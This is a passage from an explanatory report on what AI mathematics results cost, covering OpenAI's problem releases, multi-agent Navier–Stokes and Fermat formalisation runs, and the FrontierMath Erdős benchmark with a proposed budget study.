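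The gain from changing scaffolds also depends on the quality of the weaker one, because fixing a serious defect helps more than replacing one good scaffold with another. METR compared mature products with scaffolds it had used for many models and found no clear difference. In contrast, OpenAI's baseline discarded the model's reasoning, and the general-purpose scaffold in Gundlach and colleagues' data required every action to be written in Python.

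Differences in budget also explain part of the conflict. Revising a scaffold takes time and tokens that the agent could otherwise use on the task. Five rounds on Terminal-Bench left little opportunity to make up for that, while 12 hours or 2,000 actions in a single game left plenty. Fulcrum's session resets also helped most over long runs. A generous limit can also hide inefficiency. If Moalla and colleagues had capped Humanfia at what h1 spent, it would probably have solved fewer than 670 problems, and the two scaffolds would have appeared to differ in ability instead of cost.

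## Reading reports of solved problems: what the successes cost

Most of the studies described so far report failures as well as successes, but announcements that an AI system has solved an open problem often report only the success. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the results up to April as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He also said that models are very good at searching long lists of problems for the easy ones. Without the failures, readers can't tell whether a model solves one problem in two or one in a hundred.

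Unreported failures are one of several common gaps, so it's worth asking four questions of any announcement:

- How many problems did the system attempt, and who chose them?
- What did all the attempts cost, including the failures and the work of writing up and checking the solutions?
- What did people contribute, for example by giving hints, restarting runs or choosing among the answers?
- What did the system start from, such as related proofs in its training data or unpublished work by its users?

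The pilot round of First Proof, in February 2026, shows how much a count of solved problems can leave out. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Somebody had to search that output for the correct proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff interacted with the models by hand during the test, and that one proof they had thought probably correct was wrong.

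A stated cost can also be ambiguous. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) understood the company to have spent less than $2,000 on each. But *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's own statement, which puts the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. That seems to mean about $200 per problem. The figure also seems to exclude the later work, in which people used the model to write the papers and the model formalised the proofs.

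As Willison points out, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. If the model had failed on 90 more problems at $200 each, the whole effort would have cost $20,000, or $2,000 per solution.

### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI disclosed more on October 6, when it published a much larger set of results, from an unreleased model. It also gave the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the compute, and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups. The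 model therefore produced a result on about 9% of the problems.

Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 results solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also compare the 9% with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop is evidence about the model only if the two lists of problems were equally hard.

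Accounts differ on how many of the released results came from the simplest possible set-up, one agent and one prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives OpenAI's claim as "almost all". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes "most", which could mean as few as 187. Both versions describe how the model produced a successful result, and neither rules out that OpenAI sent the same prompt many times and kept the best answer. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, so readers can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

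At least one important result, about the Riemann zeta function, is an exception. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

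If the three-hour average covers all the results, it puts a rough upper limit on how much more the zeta proof used. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 20 million, all 372 results together would have used about 7.4 billion tokens, so the zeta proof can't have used more than that. If OpenAI left the exceptions out of the average, this limit doesn't apply.

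Some results also depend on others. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, which is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The cost of solving the problem from what mathematicians knew in September therefore includes the cost of those two results, and an error in either would undermine the proof.

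### Counting the failures

The average of three hours covers only the problems on which the model got a result and leaves out the other 3,600 or so. If every attempt had taken three hours, the 4,000 attempts would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result and 51 hours per complete solution.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours cost $100 to $1,000. At that rate, the whole effort would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, and each result $1,100 to $11,000.

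The assumption that failed runs take as long as successful ones is probably wrong, but it's hard to know whether they take more or less time. They often last longer, but a model may also give up early. If the failures averaged six hours, each result would have taken about 62 hours in total. If the model usually gave up after an hour, the total would be about 13 hours.

None of these figures predicts how much it will take to solve a particular problem. The chance of success varies so much from problem to problem that a mathematician who brings one to the model can't expect a proof after 32 hours. The average is useful to an organization like OpenAI, which has a long list of problems and doesn't mind which ones get solved.

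Only 78 of the 372 results in the release are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement by argument, so the release also gives little evidence that the model succeeded by brute-force search for single objects.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

A month earlier, OpenAI had used a very different approach on a single famous problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars to anyone who determined whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's agents proved that it doesn't, by showing that the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can grow without limit in a finite time. Lean has verified the proof.

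OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work:

1. On September 1, it started groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof, and others received versions that called for a disproof.
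2. A group of nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that smooth flows can break down under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
3. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
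4. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents, guided in this way, found the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

The agents did the mathematics, but people chose when to abandon the other problems and arranged for ideas to move between groups, so the result should not be attributed to 10,000 agents and a single prompt. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this movement of ideas to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups.

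The agents also started close to the goal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the main strategy, which was to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, called layers, into one that breaks down. The prize problem requires the force driving the flow to be smooth, and theirs was not, so the remaining task was to make it smooth. The agents' compute therefore went into the last step of a programme that had taken people years.

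There is a dispute over whether the agents benefited from unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for about a year, partly with OpenAI's models, and they announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about their work. It states that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before publication. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI may have had access to the work. Even the rumours were useful, because they suggested that problems of this kind were now within reach.

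Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the compute cost several million dollars. The token counts make that plausible. OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $5.2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million. Input would add to this, but OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own model. The agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems they attempted, so including the failures multiplies the cost by about 2.3. That overstates the cost per success if the Euler result counts as a second success.

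### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In Anthropic's largest published effort, agents had to write out a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rather than discover one. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. The agents had to write it in Lean in full detail, along with much of the number theory that Wiles had been able to cite.

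In August 2026, dozens of agents did this in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens and a model roughly as strong as Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Martin explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that agents without the platform duplicated one another's work.

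Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent that finds a statement too hard can split it, and any other agent can use the graph to find unproved pieces that are ready to work on. Each statement has its own file, which compiles separately, so agents don't edit each other's work and Lean can check each piece as soon as it is finished.

Accounts of the human contribution differ in emphasis. Anthropic's technical report states that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. Martin describes the run as relying on "direction from a researcher". Both can be true, since choosing what to work on next may matter a lot in a project with nearly 30,000 intermediate theorems.

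Xena's *FLT* (2026) is a post reporting an outside check by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise a modern proof of the theorem. Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator on it, and it passed. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematical library. The agents' argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, but other researchers had already formalised the smaller cases. Buzzard finds that the proof follows the early literature faithfully and adds essentially nothing to the mathematics. He is excited because it shows that AI can formalise thousands of pages of existing work.

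Buzzard had £1 million for five years of work and wonders if Anthropic spent more. At Fable 5.2 prices, 6 billion output tokens would cost $240,000. Resending input could easily double that. If output made up only 0.5% of all tokens, as in the *SWE-Marathon* runs, and the rest was cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, the input would cost about another $240,000. Neither amount includes staff time or the early attempts that failed.

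The second run, which Martin reported in November, tested whether a team could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. It used 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. One agent was the lead, instructed to divide the work among the other 999. Each agent had its own sealed-off computer, without internet access, and its own branch of the code. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. When an agent completed a proof, it submitted the code to a shared main version, where a grader checked it. The scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

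The team finished in 28.7 hours and used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first run. Its proof was a seventh as long. But the team also had a newer model and much more to start from, so these figures don't show that a shared database is three times as efficient as Prove2Me. Anthropic gave the team 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof, so the agents had less to work out. The second run does show that a strong model can coordinate 1,000 agents with general tools on a task that has been partly divided in advance.

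Earlier, on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The set-up caused these failures, not the model, and using separate machines fixed them. The 2 billion tokens don't appear to include those used in the interrupted runs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous recent result is harder to measure in compute. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Riemann hypothesis "fell" on November 20 to Alpöge, working with internal Claude models. The proof took Alpöge's time and judgement as well as tokens, so a token count for the final run would be a poor guide to what another team would need, especially one without a mathematician who had already spent months on hard problems with the same company's models.

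The compute and iteration used in unsuccessful attempts should be counted too. According to an earlier TechSpot headline, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and "found something new instead". The hypothesis was also among the Millennium problems that OpenAI gave to its agents on September 1. They didn't prove it, but OpenAI moved agents away from those problems within days, so their failure was weak evidence that the model couldn't. Less than three months later, a different company's models and a person who knew how to use them solved the problem.

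### How much of the compute was necessary

| Case | Agents | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average October result | Usually one | Equivalent of 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1–20 million (rough estimate) |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the successful group | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion output |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion output |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output |

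The Navier–Stokes attempt used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as the average October result, but it may not have needed that many. A successful attempt shows that the compute it used was enough for that model with the help it had, so it sets an upper limit on the requirement. A smaller team of agents might have found the same proof. Nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem, but nobody has reported trying Navier–Stokes with 100 agents and the same hints.

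Testing this now would be difficult. Researchers can repeat runs on a benchmark to measure how success grows with compute, but the proof of this problem is public and could contaminate any new attempt. The best substitute would be the record of the original run. If the decisive idea appeared in one small group after 20 hours, most of the 10,000 agents were probably unnecessary.

A large team may also save time without making a harder problem solvable. The Fermat proof consists of thousands of statements that agents can prove separately, so 50 agents might have done the second team's work in about 24 days with a similar number of tokens. The Navier–Stokes budget was too large for a much smaller team to use in a practical time. A single agent working at the same rate as each of the 10,000 agents in that group would have needed about a century to do as much work.

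A problem's fame is also a poor guide to the compute it needs. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If most of these took a few hours each, some celebrated problems were much easier for the model than their reputation suggested. But these are only the problems the model solved. The many it didn't solve may need a hundred times the compute, a better model, or an idea that no amount of searching would produce. To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to fix the list of problems and the budget in advance and report every attempt, as Adamczewski and Bloom did in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

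## A worked example: 68 open Erdős problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published on September 1, 2026, is one of the few tests on open problems that report every failure. To avoid the shortcomings Tao had found in announcements of solved problems, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same conjectures, scaffold and budget. One model scored 3% and the other four scored zero. We can conclude little from those scores alone, but the costs and repeated attempts tell us more.

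### The problems and the rules

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

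The choice of problems largely determines the scores. Adamczewski reports that Claude Fable 5, in a similar scaffold, resolved 44% of a random subset of the OEIS Open conjectures at $200 each. It resolved none of Bloom's 68 problems at $300 each. Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. A 3% score on Bloom's list is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on open problems in general.

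Some of the 68 conjectures are also related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new idea might resolve several of them. Three more concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each value. Proving any one of them would settle all three and add 4.4 percentage points to a model's score for one discovery.

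Each model made one attempt at each conjecture. The agent had the same basic tools as in OEIS Open, including one that reported its remaining time and money, but no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave it subagents, a persistent memory and the archive of mathematics papers. These additions had made no difference on OEIS Open, but later models may make better use of them. An attempt ended when Comparator accepted a proof or disproof, or when the agent reached $300 or 72 hours.

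In practice, the money ran out before the 72 hours did. The successful attempts in the benchmark run cost about $15 an hour, so $300 pays for about 20 hours, and 72 hours would cost about $1,100. Every failed attempt used its whole budget, so none failed because the agent stopped early.

### The results and the pricing error

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

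Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 74, which is about colouring graphs, for $218 in 15 hours. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a colouring must give joined points different colours. The problem concerns infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable, meaning that any finite piece needs only two colours once a few edges are removed. This number of edges may grow with the size of the piece, but only very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours are always enough.

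Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and the conjecture was that it grows faster. Astra proved the conjecture in 16 hours for $247.

The scaffold undercounted Astra's cost during the run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. When the scaffold stopped an attempt at what it counted as $300, the attempt had actually cost $545 to $572.

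Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores by recalculating the cost of each attempt from its token counts at the actual prices. They counted a conjecture as resolved only if the solution had cost at most $300. This changed one result. Astra had also disproved problem 1, but the solution actually cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the score.

The recalculation can't undo the effect of the wrong prices on the agent's decisions. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed it had spent about $160 and had $140 left. An agent in that position has reason to keep exploring, while one that knew its money was nearly gone might have started writing up its best idea. Adamczewski and Bloom reason that an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. That is probably true of most attempts, but it assumes the agent would have spent its first $300 the same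 way. The error may therefore have lowered Astra's score slightly.

They accepted this flaw rather than discard the run. A new run would have cost about $20,000, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI spent on all its attempts with Astra. A token limit alongside the dollar limit would have prevented the problem, because token counts don't depend on prices.

### What a solution cost

Epoch AI also made many attempts outside the benchmark run, with larger budgets and varying setups. These raised the number of conjectures Astra had resolved at least once to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The cost per solution depends heavily on which attempts are included.

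| Attempts included | Total cost | Conjectures resolved | Cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, with each attempt cut off at $300 | $20,300 | 2 | $10,100 |
| Benchmark run, as actually paid for | About $37,000 | 3 | About $12,400 |
| All attempts by Astra | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $44,000 |
| Only the cheapest successful attempt at each conjecture | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |

The first row combines the two successes at $465 with 66 failures at $300. It matches Adamczewski and Bloom's estimate of roughly $10,000 per resolution. The second row uses the real cost of the 65 attempts that reached the limit, and includes problem 1.

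If a company announced only its successes, a reader might see just the last row. The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of all spending, and the rest went on attempts that produced no proof.

Further spending also produced fewer new solutions. The benchmark run had already resolved three conjectures on a larger budget than intended. If the $220,000 includes that run, Epoch AI spent about $183,000 more to resolve two further conjectures, or roughly $92,000 each. Each further success on the remaining conjectures with the same model would probably cost more than $10,000.

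Even the $10,000 figure is very imprecise, because it is based on only two successes. The 95% interval for a success rate of 2 in 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, or from about $80,000 down to $3,000 per resolved conjecture.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra was really ahead

The benchmark scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded on two of its 68 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none of its 68. If the models were equally good and the two successes fell at random among the 136 attempts, the same model would get both about 50% of the time, because 67 of the 135 attempts left after the first success belong to the model that made it. Fisher's exact test gives the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate could be as high as 4.3% at the 95% confidence level, which is more than Astra's measured 2.9%.

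Comparing all five models helps only a little. Each of the two conjectures was resolved by exactly one model. If all five had been equally likely to resolve each one, the same model would have resolved both one time in five.

The repeated attempts are much more informative. Epoch AI ran Astra five more times on problem 74 and three more times on problem 126, and it succeeded every time. If its success rate on these problems were 69%, it would succeed in all eight attempts about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. Another model with the same 69% rate, given one attempt at each problem, would fail both about 10% of the time. Four such models would all fail both less than 0.01% of the time.

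That is strong evidence that Astra was better at these two problems than the other four models as a group, but weaker evidence that it was better than any particular one of them. The larger budgets don't explain the repeated successes, because all eight successes cost less than $300 each. But the set-up varied between attempts, and the other models didn't get the same number of tries. Giving each of the other models four more attempts at each problem would have cost at most $9,600 and made the comparison far more convincing.

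Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol without needing more tokens. Because of the pricing error, each Astra attempt could use about as many tokens as a Sol attempt. At Astra's real prices, $300 pays for only about half that many, and both of its counted solutions cost less than $300.

### A small curve from two problems

In the same repeated attempts, the chance of success grew with spending. The six disproofs of problem 74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271, and the four proofs of problem 126 cost $154, $194, $247 and $249.

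| Spending limit | Problem 74: successes within the limit | Problem 126: successes within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $100 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| $200 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| $250 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| $300 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

Of the six attempts on problem 74, two would have succeeded with $100 each, four with $200 and all six with $300. A single $300 attempt was also a better use of money than three $100 attempts, which would resolve the problem about 80% of the time by the standard pass@k estimator. On problem 126, no number of $100 attempts like these would have been enough.

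With so few attempts, the curve is only a rough estimate. Two successes in six are compatible with a true success rate from 4% to 78%. The curve also combines attempts with different budgets and agent configurations as if they were alike.

After a quick first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of problem 126. The proofs of problem 126 also differ in strength. One shows that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the square root of n, another gives the cube root and another only the eighth root. All three prove the conjecture, so they get the same credit on the benchmark, although a mathematician would prefer the square-root bound.

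### Problems solved in some attempts but not others

Astra resolved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, at costs of $363 and $617. Neither solution would have counted under the $300 limit, but the benchmark attempts at the two problems probably failed for different reasons.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture states that if n is at least k, every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k points. Astra's proof is surprisingly short. For every possible ordering of the graph's points, it counts the edges from the first point to later ones. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, if some tree on k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more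 edges than this contains every such tree.

The benchmark attempt at this problem cost at least $545 and didn't produce a proof, while another attempt produced one for $363, so a larger budget alone doesn't explain the success. The proof is easy to write down once someone has the key idea, and Astra may have found that idea in one attempt and not in the others.

Problem 571 concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a particular smaller graph. Bloom considers Astra's proof the most difficult of the five. It cost $617, which is more than the spending limit for any attempt in the benchmark run, so the benchmark attempt may have been pursuing a workable approach when it reached that limit. Astra disproved Problem 1 in two of four attempts, with what seems to be essentially the same argument, but one cost $405 and the other cost $1,384 and took 84 hours.

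After one success in three attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If it is one in three, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures that Astra didn't resolve, or about three at each, so Astra might have resolved some of them with more attempts.

Several of the problems that went unsolved in the experiment have since been solved. By October 29, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, 12 more than at the start of September. The list includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's October release. The 17 solutions aren't a 25% score for any model, because the attempts behind them had no common budget or scaffold.

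### The extra work of writing in Lean

An agent that failed may have had a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. When others later formalised it, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library.

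Ordinary written proofs can be far cheaper. In the third round of First Proof, Astra's written answers cost $3.60 per problem, and most were correct. But those problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages and were probably much easier, so we can't use the gap between $3.60 and $300 to measure how much Lean adds to the cost.

The work needed to formalise a problem also depends on the field. Graph theory often needs few definitions and little background, and three of Astra's five solutions are in that area. A problem that draws on a lot of modern theory may take much more work to formalise, even if it is no harder for the model to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the company's other collection of open problems doesn't use Lean, partly so that it can include problems that are hard to formalise.

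Newer models are getting better at formalising proofs. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level formalisation tasks. In one task, the published proof depended on three theorems that Lean's library lacked, and the model found a way to avoid them. A later model could therefore score higher on FrontierMath Erdős because it is better at formalisation, even if it is no better at finding proofs.

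### A design for a systematic budget study

Adamczewski and Bloom call for a study of how many more conjectures a model resolves when it gets larger budgets or more tries. Their own extra attempts can't answer this, because the budget, the number of tries and the set-up all varied from problem to problem. A better study could work like this:

1. Choose 24 conjectures in advance: the 12 that joined the list of solved problems after the start of September, and 12 drawn at random from the 51 still open. The solved ones are useful because a failure on them can't be due to an impossible problem. Leave out any conjecture that the model under test has already resolved, since including it would favour that model.
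2. Use a model whose training data end before August 2026, so that it can't have learned any of the solutions. Keep the scaffold, model version and prices fixed throughout.
3. Spend up to $3,000 on each conjecture in each of three ways: three attempts at $1,000, ten at $300 and thirty at $100. Tell the agent its true limit each time, and record tokens as well as dollars.
4. Make all the planned attempts, even after one succeeds. Rerun any attempt that a technical fault interrupts, and report every result.
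5. Whenever an attempt fails, have the agent hand in its best argument in ordinary prose. If referees find the argument correct, give the agent a separate budget to formalise it.

The attempts could cost up to $216,000, slightly less than Epoch AI spent on Astra, and the referees and extra formalisation would cost more on top of that. The three ways of dividing the money would show whether a few long attempts resolve more conjectures than many short ones. Comparing the first $300 of the $1,000 attempts with the attempts capped at $300 would measure how much agents change their pace when they know their budget, an effect that the pricing error left unmeasured. The written arguments would show whether an attempt failed in the mathematics or in the formalisation.

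Even this study could detect only large differences. A paired test needs at least six conjectures that one method resolves and the other doesn't, and a model might resolve fewer than six of the 24 in total. Using all 68 conjectures would help, but could cost $612,000.

A pilot on easier problems would be a sensible start. On OEIS Open, Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. The same design with limits of $50, $15 and $5 would cost at most $45,000 for 100 of those conjectures. It would produce many more successes per dollar, and would show whether telling agents their budget affects the results before anyone pays for $1,000 attempts. The curve could still have quite a different shape on Bloom's harder problems.
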